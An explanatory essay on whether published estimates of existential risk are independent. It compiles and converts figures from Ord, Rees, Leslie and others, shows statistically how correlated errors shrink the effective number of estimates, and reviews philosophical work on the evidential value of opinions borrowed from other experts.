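# Are Published Existential Risk Estimates Independent of One Another?

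## Tables of existential risk estimates and the question of independence

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. This definition is based on a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk*, a later paper, gives a fuller version that refers to Earth-originating intelligent life and its potential for "desirable future development". An existential risk estimate is a stated probability that such a catastrophe happens within a given period, either from all causes or from a single one such as nuclear war. Philosophers, astronomers, forecasters and the audience of at least one conference have offered such estimates since the 1990s, and researchers have compiled estimates from different authors into tables. In one such table, three of the eight figures for total risk per century lie between 17% and 21%. The experts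 appear to agree, and their agreement would be strong evidence if they had reached their figures separately.

### No frequency to check against

Nobody can check an estimate of the probability of human extinction the way an insurer can check its estimate of house fires against the number of houses that burn. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) explains that extinction has never happened, so it has no relative frequency. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* extends the point to the most severe global catastrophes in general. A long safe past is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only look back on a history in which people survived. Researchers call the resulting gap in the record an anthropic shadow.

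Most estimators therefore report a degree of belief. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, found that 45% of their 66 sources relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. These included every source on artificial intelligence.

Records of smaller disasters give limited help in estimating extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses an example with unusually good data, a catalogue of over 13,000 terrorist attacks across 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, and extending that curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the data cover about three orders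 of magnitude and the extension runs for another seven. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the answer a thousand times smaller. Beard and colleagues found a real dispute of this kind over the risk that influenza research starts a pandemic, in which two sets of calculations used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence about which estimates were more accurate. An author who gives extinction by then a 1% chance gives survival 99%, and an author who gives extinction 17% gives survival 83%, so survival would favour the first estimate over the second by a factor of only 1.2. Because the outcome would provide so little evidence, the closest thing to a check on one author's estimate is other authors' estimates. How good that check is depends on whether the other authors would have made the same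 mistake.

### Two linked compilations

The appendix to the review by Beard and two colleagues contains 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They wanted to judge methods, so they recorded how each estimate was made. In an earlier version of the review, Rowe and Beard describe the search, which began with three existing catalogues of literature, including the bibliography of a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, and continued through citations and conversations with colleagues. The appendix also includes Pamlin and Armstrong's own estimates, so their report supplied some of the rows and helped determine which others the compilers would find.

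In the spring of 2020, Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, built a second compilation on the first. Aird (2020) took many figures from the appendix and added others from books, podcasts, interviews and web articles, in a public spreadsheet to which readers could suggest additions. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, where the appendix originated, now presents the two compilations together as a repository for "collective judgement" in the field. It also cautions researchers against repeating the estimates as facts, and against combining them without carefully examining how they interact.

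One copy of Aird's sheet, as it stood on 20 May 2020, has extra columns that convert eight estimates of total risk to a chance per century. Five come from books or papers by the philosophers Toby Ord and John Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees, and Wells and Simpson, who each gave a risk per year. The philosopher Will MacAskill gave his estimate on a podcast, and another comes from users of Metaculus, a forecasting website. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the last, which comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford.

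| Estimator | Original figure | Outcome and period | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | about 1 in 6 | existential catastrophe by 2120 | 17% |
| Oxford conference survey, 2008 | 19% (median) | human extinction before 2100 | 20.5% |
| MacAskill, 2019/2020 | 1% | existential risk in the 21st century | 1.25% |
| Leslie, 1996 | 30% or more | human extinction within five centuries | 6.9% |
| Rees, 2003 | 50% | present civilisation fails to survive the century | 51% |
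| Metaculus users, 2019 | 1% (median) | no living humans on 1 January 2100 | 1.25% |
| Wells, 2009 | 0.3–0.4% a year | human extinction | 29.6% |
| Simpson, 2016 | 0.2% a year | "global catastrophic risk" | 18.1% |

The conversion assumes the risk is the same every year. If an author gives a probability *p* for a period of *T* years, the probability for a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(100/*T*). For Leslie, *p* is 0.3 and *T* is 500, which gives 1 − 0.7^(1/5), or 6.9%. This figure depends on the assumption of constant risk, since an author who thought all the danger lay in the next hundred years would assign the full 30% to this century.

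The estimates cover different outcomes as well as different periods. Ord counts any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, including ruin that leaves survivors, while the Metaculus question covers only the case in which no humans are left alive. Rees gave odds on the survival of present civilisation, which could collapse without anything close to human extinction. Simpson's phrase, "global catastrophic risk", has no precise definition, and according to *Extinction of the human species* only some of the catastrophes it covers would end in extinction. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out in *Existential Risk Assessment* that even the central term, "existential catastrophe", can have a normative sense, which depends on what one values, or a non-normative one.

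Smaller choices about which estimates and values to use also affect the average. The mean of the eight converted figures is 18.2% and the median is 17.6%, but without Rees the mean drops to 13.5%. For Metaculus, the copy uses the median answer of 1% rather than the mean of 8%. Four further rows, including Bostrom's "probably at or above 25%", have no converted figure because the copy gives no number of years for them.

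### Anchors and cascades

Aird collected these estimates partly because he worried about how people use them. He feared anchoring, in which a number seen earlier influences a later judgment, and information cascades, in which people follow earlier opinions and set aside their own evidence. He announced the spreadsheet under his forum name in *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020), which begins with the Oxford survey. He bet that most of his readers had seen the survey's numbers, and he believed they had contributed to his own change of career. Yet Sandberg and Bostrom describe an informal questionnaire that asked conference participants for their "best guess", and the appendix reports 13 respondents. Aird expected the same pattern with Ord's figures, perhaps for another dozen years.

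A question on the same forum, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk*, illustrates how this happens. The user who posted it had a working figure of "~10% or 5-19%" for the risk up to 2100, based on four documents. Two were the Oxford survey and the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change that used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year as an upper-bound modelling assumption. The other two were a magazine article that cited the survey and a report that cited both the survey and the Review. The figures in the four documents therefore come largely from two of them, and Aird left the Stern figure out of his sheet because nobody had meant it as an estimate. The user could not tell where the magazine's lower figure of 5% came from.

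Aird tried to reduce anchoring in two ways. He linked to a blank spreadsheet at the top of his post so that readers could write down their own numbers before seeing anyone else's. He also hoped that a wide range of estimates would "throw anchors in many directions", so that their effects would partly cancel. This can work if the anchors lie on both sides of the truth. If most are too high, or most too low, a reader who has seen them all ends up with the same error and more confidence in it. Aird seems to have been aware of this. On the front page of the spreadsheet of estimates, he warns that they are "unlikely to be very independent", since many estimators had probably seen one another's figures and talked at length. He kept the warning in the May 2023 version. His slides for a later talk, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, list overstating agreement among the possible harms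 of such a collection.

titotal describes how a cascade could run from start to finish. A prominent thinker writes a report on some new danger and, asked for a probability, throws out 5%. A few colleagues read the report. When their turn comes to give a figure, they anchor on the 5%, or defer to its author, and land nearby. Others in the community now see a number of clever people at around 5% and feel in no position to differ, and before long 5% is the "moderate" view. Nobody need have decided to copy anybody. Had the first thinker said 0.1%, titotal suggests, that might have become the norm, and in either case the group would be more confident than its evidence allows.

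The story is hypothetical, and titotal does not trace any actual estimate along this path. Some of the evidence in the same essay even fits it poorly. AI experts who answered a survey question about extinction within five years gave chances from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, a spread of ten orders of magnitude. People who had all copied a single number would not differ that much. A cascade may still have formed among the smaller group of people whose figures end up in the tables, but only evidence about those people and their numbers can show whether it did.

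### Agreement and independence

Two questions are easy to run together here. Do the figures agree? And if they do, is the agreement independent?

The estimates of total risk agree roughly, and only in places. The highest of the eight converted figures is about 40 times the lowest, with a cluster around 17–21%. For single hazards the spread can be far wider. For engineered pandemics, the sheet lists about 3% from Ord for existential catastrophe by 2120 and 2% from the Oxford survey for extinction by 2100. It also lists 0.0001% from Pamlin and Armstrong for synthetic biology and 0.0002% from James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, for extinction from engineered pandemics. The figures within each pair are close, but the two pairs are about four orders of magnitude apart. Unless the differences in outcome explain the whole gap, at least one pair must be badly wrong, so close agreement between two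 estimates does not guarantee that either is accurate.

The second question is whether the errors in the estimates are related. Each estimate equals the true probability plus some error, so two estimates are close when their errors are about equal. Both errors may be small, or both may be large and in the same direction. Estimates are independent if knowing the error in one would not help predict the error in another, and their errors are correlated if they tend to go in the same direction. A table lists estimates but not their errors, so readers cannot tell from the figures alone whether the estimates are independent. Correlated errors also lower the effective number of estimates, which is the number of independent estimates that would be as informative as the full set.

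The usual case for averaging opinions depends on their independence. Beard and colleagues explain that if each person has some slight signal of the truth and judges independently, mistakes in different directions cancel as the group grows. Averaging does not remove a bias that the whole group shares, and estimators can come to share one in at least four ways.

Published estimates may use the same evidence. Martin Hellman, an early analyst of nuclear risk, counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to Rowe and Beard, he left out some other candidates, such as the Berlin crisis of 1961, to avoid sounding alarmist. Anthony Barrett and colleagues later took their model's range for the frequency of crises from Hellman, and Dave Denkenberger took the annual probability of nuclear war for his model, which is in Aird's sheet, from Barrett.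 If Hellman's count is too low, all three estimates share the error, however carefully the rest of the work was done.

Estimates can also depend on one another through a shared argument, even where there is hardly any evidence. Leslie, Wells and Simpson all draw on the doomsday argument, which treats a person's place in human history as if it were a random draw. On this reasoning, the humans born so far are very probably at least 5% of all who will ever live, so a very long future is improbable. Philosophers dispute the argument, and Beard and colleagues rate this type of method "Very Low" for rigour. The three converted figures range from 6.9% to 29.6% because they rest on different assumptions, for example about how the risk is spread over time. Despite these differences, three of the table's eight rows would lose support at once if the argument failed.

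People can also influence one another's estimates through anchoring or through deference, which means moving one's estimate toward another person's because that person holds it. Beard and colleagues note that organisers often run expert surveys at conferences, where participants can sway one another, and that collecting anonymous answers remotely might not help enough in such close-knit communities. Ideally, each author would give an independent impression, the figure they would give without taking account of anyone else's. Aird could label Rohin Shah's estimate of roughly 5% for one kind of AI catastrophe as something like this, since Shah had called it his opinion before "updating on other people's views". Most rows have no such note. Influence can also push estimates apart, as when Fodor wrote in direct reply to Ord, largely to show how far he disagreed.

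Selection can make estimates similar even when the estimators have had no contact. People who think the risk is negligible seldom spend years studying it or publish an estimate, so those who do publish tend to be worried. MichaelA suggests that the estimators are in effect "selected for" above-average pessimism. Compilers then make a further selection when they choose which estimates to list. Aird noted an online survey of 395 people in the United States, whose median answer was 5% for extinction within 100 years, but kept it out of the main list because he was less interested in the general public's estimates.

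Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A blank spreadsheet protects against influence if people fill it in before they have seen the well-known estimates, but Aird thought most of his readers had already seen them. It doesn't correct errors that everyone shares, such as a miscounted list of nuclear crises or a faulty argument they have all read. Asking outsiders reduces selection, but those who know little about the subject may rely on the first published figure they find.

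## How correlated errors change what agreement is worth

The effective number of estimates in a table depends on how many it contains and how strongly their errors are correlated. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981), Robert Winkler modelled how to combine the opinions of several experts whose errors may be correlated, and found that the combined opinion was "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence".

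### The error of an average

Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, and none of them tends to estimate too high or too low. Each person's error has variance σ², the average squared error, so σ is roughly the size of a typical error. Every pair of errors has correlation ρ, so the product of two people's errors is ρσ² on average.

The error of the group's average is the sum of the *n* errors divided by *n*. Squaring the sum gives *n* terms in which an error multiplies itself, each worth σ² on average, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms in which one person's error multiplies another's, each worth ρσ². The error variance of the average is therefore

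[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

Only the second part of the bracket shrinks as the group grows, so the variance never falls below ρσ². *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025), a study of surveys of economic forecasters, links the formula to a common factor. Each error then has a part that everybody shares, with variance ρσ², and a personal part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging cancels the personal parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. In the chain of nuclear estimates that began with Martin Hellman's count of crises, any mistake in the count belongs to the shared part.

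The average of *m* independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for *m* gives the effective number of estimates:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

With ten estimates, a correlation of 0.2 gives an effective number of 3.6. A correlation of 0.5 gives 1.8, and 0.8 gives 1.2. Adding more estimates helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is a positive correlation. At a correlation of 0.5 the ceiling is 2, so a thousand estimates would still be worth less than two independent ones.

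Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits in general. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and they called the upper bounds "remarkably low". The result surprised enough people that Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) wrote *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* to explain it intuitively. They asked how much information an additional expert adds when that expert's errors are correlated with those of the experts already consulted, and the answer is usually very little.

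The benefit of adding estimates also shrinks fast. Going from *k* estimates to *k* + 1 lowers the variance by σ²(1 − ρ)/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging five estimates lowers the variance from σ² to 0.6σ², and adding fifteen more lowers it only to 0.525σ². Diebold and colleagues treat a correlation of about 0.5 as realistic, and the correlations they measured among American forecasters were higher.

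An estimate from outside the group can add much more information than another from within it. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.22 independent ones. An eleventh from the same circle raises this to 1.222, a gain of less than 0.003. If the eleventh estimator is instead from outside, equally accurate, and makes errors unrelated to the group's, the best weighting of the two sources is worth 2.22.

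### Why dependence makes a table look more certain

Readers of a table see only how far apart the estimates are, and they are likely to take a narrow spread as a sign that the average is accurate.

The shared part of the error doesn't affect the spread, because it moves every estimate by the same amount. *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) derived this for financial analysts who forecast company earnings. The expected variance among the forecasts is σ²(1 − ρ), so the visible spread is about σ√(1 − ρ). *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* (Lahiri, Peng and Sheng, 2020) likewise finds that a typical forecaster's uncertainty in a panel equals the disagreement among the forecasters plus the volatility of their common shock, which disagreement alone leaves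 out.

A reader who assumes the estimates are independent would divide their visible spread by √*n* to get the standard error, the typical size of the error in their average. The table below gives this naive figure and the true one for ten estimates, each typically off by a factor of ten (σ = 1 on a log₁₀ scale).

| Correlation ρ | Effective number | Visible spread | Naive standard error | True standard error |
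|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.91 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions as the correlation rises. The estimates draw closer together, which makes their average look more accurate although it is becoming less accurate. At a correlation of 0.8, the naive standard error is less than a sixth of the true one.

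Suppose the ten estimates have a geometric mean of 1% and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. A reader who relies on the visible spread would be 95% confident that the truth lies between about 0.5% and 1.9%. With the true standard error, which accounts for the correlation, the 95% range is about 0.02% to 60%.

### What a single column cannot reveal

A table of estimates doesn't show how strongly their errors are correlated, so the table alone isn't enough to correct for the correlation. The visible spread determines only the product σ²(1 − ρ), and many pairs of σ and ρ give the same product. A spread of 0.45 orders of magnitude could come from ten people whose errors are independent and typically 0.45 orders, which would make the standard error of their average 0.14. The same spread could come from ten people whose errors are typically one order with a correlation of 0.8, for a standard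 error of 0.91, or two orders with a correlation of 0.95, for a standard error of 1.95.

Barron and colleagues found a way to recover the correlation, but it requires an outcome. If *D* is the expected variance among the forecasts and *E* is the expected squared error of their average, then

ρ = (*E* − *D*/*n*) / (*E* + *D* − *D*/*n*).

Researchers can compare analysts' forecasts with the earnings that companies later report, and they can collect the errors over many companies and years. Nobody can compute *E* for an existential risk estimate. Even if one question resolved, it would give only a single squared error, which is a poor guide to the average.

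The statistical literature assumes that past cases are available. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of work, Winkler suggested estimating the variances and correlations from data, starting from a prior distribution over their possible values. Without data, whoever chooses the prior in effect chooses the answer. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that if experts' evidence can be correlated in any way, the number of past cases needed to learn a near-optimal way of combining their forecasts can be exponentially large. If the experts are independent given the true answer, the number of cases that suffices does not depend on how many experts there are. Assuming independence therefore greatly reduces the number of past cases needed, which may be one reason people assume it.

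Comparing several columns does not solve the problem either. If two authors both rate engineered pandemics as far more dangerous than natural ones, their figures will be correlated across hazards whether they share a mistake or are both right. The relevant correlation, ρ, is between their errors, and measuring those errors again requires knowing the truth. Evidence about ρ has to come from elsewhere, such as the origins of the numbers, the people who produced them, experiments on how people respond to one another's figures, and fields where the answer eventually became known.

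### Counting the same report twice

Correlation also matters for a reader who uses other people's estimates to update their own. Suppose a reader gives some catastrophe a 1% chance, which is odds of 1 to 99. An expert who started from the same 1% looks at some evidence and reports 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The expert's evidence must have multiplied the odds by 11. This multiplier is called the likelihood ratio, and it means the evidence was 11 times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The reader, who has no other evidence, should move to 10% as well.

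Four more experts now report 10%. If each of them found a separate piece of evidence, so that the five reports are independent given the truth, the reader should multiply the odds by 11 five times, which gives about 1,600 to 1, or 99.9%. If the other four read the first expert's report and repeated its figure, the five reports contain only one piece of evidence, so the reader should multiply once and the answer is still 10%.

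*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) covers replicated experts, independent experts, and the cases between them. In that model, many replicated experts are no more accurate than one, while independent experts reinforce one another in proportion to their number. In a normal model with equal correlations, the group's log likelihood ratio is one expert's log likelihood ratio times the effective number of reports. For the five reports of 10%, a correlation of 0.1 would leave the reader at 98%, while correlations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would give 89%, 35% and 15%. Five identical figures can therefore support almost any conclusion from 10% upward, depending on the correlation, which cannot be determined from the figures themselves.

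Few people who consult a table of existential risk estimates multiply likelihood ratios. Most look at the middle of the range or take an average, and five reports of 10% average 10% whether or not they are independent. This protects readers from the worst double counting, although it underuses the evidence if the reports really are independent. Readers still double count if they treat the number of agreeing experts as a further reason for confidence in the 10%.

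### Shared information and shared error

Estimates can be correlated because people share accurate information or because they share mistaken beliefs. The formulas are the same in both cases, but how much to trust the average depends on which case applies.

In the simplest version of Barron and colleagues' model, each analyst combines public evidence, which everyone has seen, with one private clue. The precision of a piece of evidence is one divided by its error variance. If the public evidence has precision *h* and each private clue has precision *s*, each analyst's error variance is 1/(*h* + *s*), and the correlation between any two analysts' errors is *h*/(*h* + *s*). Better public evidence therefore lowers each analyst's error variance and raises the correlation between their errors.

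For example, if *h* and *s* both equal 1, the correlation is 0.5 and the average of ten analysts has an error variance of 0.275. If the public evidence becomes nine times as precise, the correlation rises to 0.9 and the error variance of the average falls to 0.091. The effective number of analysts drops from 1.8 to 1.1, but the average is much more accurate because each analyst is more accurate. The effective number compares a group only with one of its own members, so a number near 1 may be enough if the members are all accurate.

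Estimates of a hazard with a long and reliable public record may therefore be close together for a good reason. But the public evidence on extinction is thin, and much of what estimators share is arguments and assumptions. If these are mistaken, the estimates will be both correlated and far off. Estimates that all relied on a faulty version of the doomsday argument would be as highly correlated as estimates that all relied on the same accurate measurements.

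Even when the shared information is sound, a simple average does not make the best use of it. Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) studies how to combine expert opinions that are dependent because the experts share information. Suppose two analysts each study 20 cases to estimate how often something happens, with ten of the cases in common. Together they have seen 30 different cases, 1.5 times as many as either has seen alone. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so the average of their two estimates has an effective number of only 1.33. It falls short of 1.5 because the average counts the ten shared cases twice. Pooling all 30 cases and counting each one once would require the case lists as well as the two estimates.

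### Pushing an average away from 50%

If people hold separate pieces of evidence, the average of their probabilities is too cautious. Suppose ten forecasters each give an event a 70% chance, each for a different reason. Each stays fairly close to 50% because there is evidence they have not seen. The other nine have seen some of that evidence, and it points the same way, so their combined evidence supports a probability much higher than 70%.

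*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* generalizes this. An aggregate is efficient if it combines everyone's information without losing or distorting any of it. When forecasters have different information and use it accurately, no aggregate that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts is efficient in practice. Means and medians stay within that range.

Researchers who combine forecasts therefore sometimes push the average away from 50%, which they call extremizing. Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues argued for this in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One reason is that each forecaster lacks some of what the others know. The other is that the probability scale has ends. Someone who should say 98% can err by only two points upward but by many more downward, so random errors pull the average toward the middle.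 In the same year, Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed converting each probability to log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), then averaging the results and multiplying that average by a constant greater than 1.

The more information the forecasters share, the smaller the constant should be. In the equal-correlation model, with 50% as the starting point, the right constant is the effective number. For the ten forecasters at 70%, independent evidence would justify a constant of 10 and an answer above 99.9%. At a correlation of 0.2 the answer is 95%, at 0.5 it is 82%, and at 0.8 it is 74%. If everyone has seen the same evidence, the constant is 1 and the plain average of 70% is correct.

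Rare events pose a further difficulty because the starting point may be far from 50%. If the members of a group all began at 1% and now say 10%, their evidence has pushed them upward, so separate evidence should push the group's estimate higher still. With an effective number of 2, the group's estimate becomes 55%. Doubling the log odds in the standard way instead lowers it from 10% to 1.2%. Most published existential risk estimates are below 50%, and their authors have no agreed starting point, so even the direction of the correction is open to dispute.

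Asa Palley and Jack Soll took a different approach to shared information in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). In their method, which they call pivoting, each person gives an estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's estimates. The prediction helps separate the information people share from what each knows privately.

Suppose the shared evidence points to a risk of 1 in 1,000, people's private clues point on average to 1 in 10, and everyone gives the two kinds of evidence equal weight. On a logarithmic scale, their average estimate is 1%. Each person then predicts the others' average. They know the others have seen the shared evidence but must guess at their private clues, and their best guess is their own estimate. Their predictions are therefore closer to the shared evidence, averaging about 0.3%. The gap between 1% and 0.3% indicates that the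 private clues favor a higher risk. The simplest form of pivoting raises the average by the same distance on the logarithmic scale, to about 3.2%. With ten people, and each private clue as precise as the shared evidence, the best possible estimate would be 6.6%, so pivoting corrects part of the average's error.

Pivoting reduces the excess weight on shared information, but it cannot find errors. If the private clues all have the same hidden bias, it moves the average further in the wrong direction. It also requires people to predict one another's estimates sensibly, and someone must have asked for those predictions when collecting the estimates. A compiled table gives only the estimates.

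### Where the simple model breaks down

In any real table of estimates, the correlation varies from pair to pair, because some authors worked from the same source and others never read each other. Diebold and colleagues prove that the variance formula for the average of a whole set of estimates remains exact if σ² stands for the mean variance and ρ for the mean covariance between pairs divided by that mean variance. The effective number of estimates in a plain average can therefore be small because a few pairs are almost identical or because all pairs are moderately correlated.

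Correlated errors undermine the case for weighting every row of the table equally. Suppose a table has ten equally accurate estimates, eight of which are copies of one figure, while the other two are independent of it and of each other. The plain average gives the copied figure a weight of 80%, and its effective number of independent estimates is about 1.5. Deleting seven of the copies and averaging the remaining three rows raises this to 3. A compiler who knew where the numbers came from could therefore make the table more informative by removing the copies. In more complicated cases, the effective number may be hard to determine. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) gives an exact equivalent number of independent experts for some kinds of dependence but only upper and lower bounds for others.

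The model also assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. Selection can violate this assumption. If mostly pessimists publish, every estimate may contain the same upward bias *b*, which adds *b*² to the squared error of the average regardless of the number of estimates or the value of ρ. With a bias of half an order of magnitude, the average of a hundred otherwise independent estimates would typically be wrong by about half an order of magnitude, while the formula without bias predicts a tenth of an order of magnitude. For a single unresolved question, nobody can distinguish a lasting bias from a shared error that happened to be large this time.

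The model is least reliable for high estimates, because normal errors on a scale of orders of magnitude have no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 100%. The choice of average matters too. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 50%, the ordinary mean is about 5%, but the average on the logarithmic scale is about 0.2%. The model also requires everyone to estimate the same quantity. When rows refer to different outcomes, as in the eight-row table of total risk, some of the spread comes from that difference rather than from error.

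Errors can also be negatively correlated. Someone writing to rebut a high estimate may go too low, and their error may then tend to offset the error in the estimate they are answering. Two equally accurate estimates with a correlation of −0.5 have an effective number of 4. The effect is limited in larger groups because *n* people cannot all err in opposite directions from one another, so their common correlation cannot be lower than −1/(*n* − 1).

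### A central expert

When experts talk before giving their estimates, the conversations change both the accuracy of the average and how the table of estimates looks. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, models a single round of conversation in which each expert hears their contacts' estimates, averages them with their own, and reports the result. An outsider who doesn't know about these conversations then averages the reports.

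Suppose three experts start with estimates of 1, 5 and 3, which average 3. The expert at 5 talks to both of the others, who do not talk to each other, and each expert then reports the average of their own estimate and those they heard. The reports become 3, 3 and 4, and their average rises to 3.33. If the expert at 1 had been in the middle, the average would have fallen to 2.67. The central expert's opinion enters the final figure more often than anyone else's, even though everybody behaved reasonably.

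In a large group where everyone talks only to one central expert, that expert's original estimate gets about half the total weight. Fernandes shows that the error variance becomes σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)*Q*], where ρ is the correlation before anyone talks and *Q* measures how unevenly the conversations spread people's influence. *Q* equals 1/*n* when everyone has the same number of contacts, which gives the same variance as no talk at all, and it approaches 1/4 in a large group with a single centre. For 100 experts with an initial correlation of 0.2, a single centre raises the variance by 91%, which cuts the effective number of independent estimates from 4.8 to 2.5. The variance in such a group is lowest with 15 people, and recruiting more than that increases it. Dividing the 100 experts into four separate, equal groups, each with its own central expert, raises the effective number to about 4.

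When every expert talks to every other expert, none has extra influence, and their average is as accurate as it would have been if they hadn't talked. But they now all report the same number, even though the error in their average is as large as before.

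## Whether an opinion borrowed from another expert adds evidence

In Fernandes's model, experts average what they hear from their contacts into their own opinions. Real estimators may do less, simply repeating an earlier figure for existential risk, or more, working through the argument behind it and settling on a number close by. Both would look the same in a compiled table. Philosophers have argued since 2001 over whether either kind of borrowed opinion gives a reader any evidence beyond what the original gave.

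### Leaders and followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many take each side. His doubts about counting come from the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more by hearing them. Similarly, a fourth person who repeats a rumour does not make it more credible if all four took it uncritically from one source.

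Goldman makes the argument precise with likelihood ratios. Suppose a leader asserts a claim and a follower agrees. The likelihood ratio for the two opinions together is the ratio for the leader's opinion alone, multiplied by

P(follower agrees | leader asserts the claim, and it is true) ÷ P(follower agrees | leader asserts the claim, and it is false).

This factor measures all the evidence the follower adds. A blind follower always agrees, whether the leader is right or wrong, so the factor is 1. A follower who sometimes disagrees can also add no evidence. If the follower agrees 90% of the time whether the leader is right or wrong, the factor is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and it would also be 1 at 80% or 40%. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If the follower agrees 90% of the time when the leader is right but only 60% of the time when the leader is wrong, the factor is 1.5.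 A reader who was at 50% after hearing the leader would then move to 60%.

This more discriminating follower's dissent would be stronger evidence than their agreement. They dissent 10% of the time when the leader is right and 40% when the leader is wrong, so dissent would divide the odds that the leader is right by four and take the same reader from 50% to 20%. Dissent by the 90/90 follower, like agreement, would not change the reader's estimate.

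Goldman's formula applies to claims that are either true or false, so it has to be adapted for existential risk estimates, which are numbers. Suppose an earlier author puts the risk at 10%, and a later estimator reads the figure, examines the argument for it and arrives at 8%. A reader could compare the claim that 10% is about right with the claim that it is ten times too high, and judge how likely the later estimator was to end up near 10% in each case. If the chances are 90% and 60%, the later estimate multiplies the odds that 10% is about right by 1.5. If the earlier figure influenced the estimator so strongly that they would have landed near it 85% of the time even when it was ten times too high, the factor falls to 1.06.

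Small factors can still combine into a large one. If six followers of the 90/60 kind each made a separate check, together they would multiply the odds by about 11, as much as the single expert whose evidence moved a reader from 1% to 10% in the double-counting example.

Goldman describes how a follower's factor could exceed 1. The follower might reach the belief without going through the leader, as when two people witness the same event or two laboratories run separate experiments. Or they might listen to the leader's reasons, think of objections the leader never considered, and agree only after answering them. The estimator who examined the case for 10% and ended at 8% may have done this, and readers could check if there were a written account of the objections as well as the final estimate.

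Goldman thinks scientists who regularly criticise one another may deserve to be presumed partly independent. He also reports the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that people may count experts as independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Readers of existential risk estimates do have such evidence, starting with Aird's warning on the front page of his spreadsheet. Goldman points out that when experts divide into camps of unequal size, the smaller camp can carry more weight if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another.

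### Followers who check, and followers who choose well

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. He argues that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. He also gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. He still thinks the principle points toward an important truth, which he explains using the economics of information cascades.

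Jennifer Lackey argued against the same principle in 2013, and Barnett sets out her argument and replies to it in *Belief Dependence*. Lackey separates followers who parrot a source from those who rely on it autonomously. Autonomous followers assess how reliable the source is, watch for signs that it is wrong and compare what it tells them with what they already believe, so their agreement adds support. Agreement from followers who parrot it adds none, but Lackey thinks their irrationality explains this without a special principle about dependence.

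Barnett's main example is a logic exam on which a student, Chad, copies Beth's answer. Suppose Chad double-checks what he copies and has a 50% chance of finding and correcting a mistake. If he never spoils a correct answer, he always agrees with Beth when she is right and agrees half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement multiplies the odds that her answer is right by a factor of 2. If he double-checks but never changes an answer, the factor is 1. An estimator who carefully reviews an earlier argument, but would have stayed near its conclusion whatever they found, is in the same position as Chad when he never changes an answer.

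Followers may also add evidence by choosing their leader well, even if they check none of the leader's claims. In Barnett's version of this case, Chad satisfies himself that Beth is a good logician and then copies her answer without looking at the problem. His agreement is evidence that he judged her reliable, and so indirectly that her answer is right. Barnett adds that the support comes from Chad's favourable judgment. If an onlooker already knows about that judgment, learning that Chad copied Beth adds nothing, and the judgment would have counted just as much if he had missed the exam through illness.

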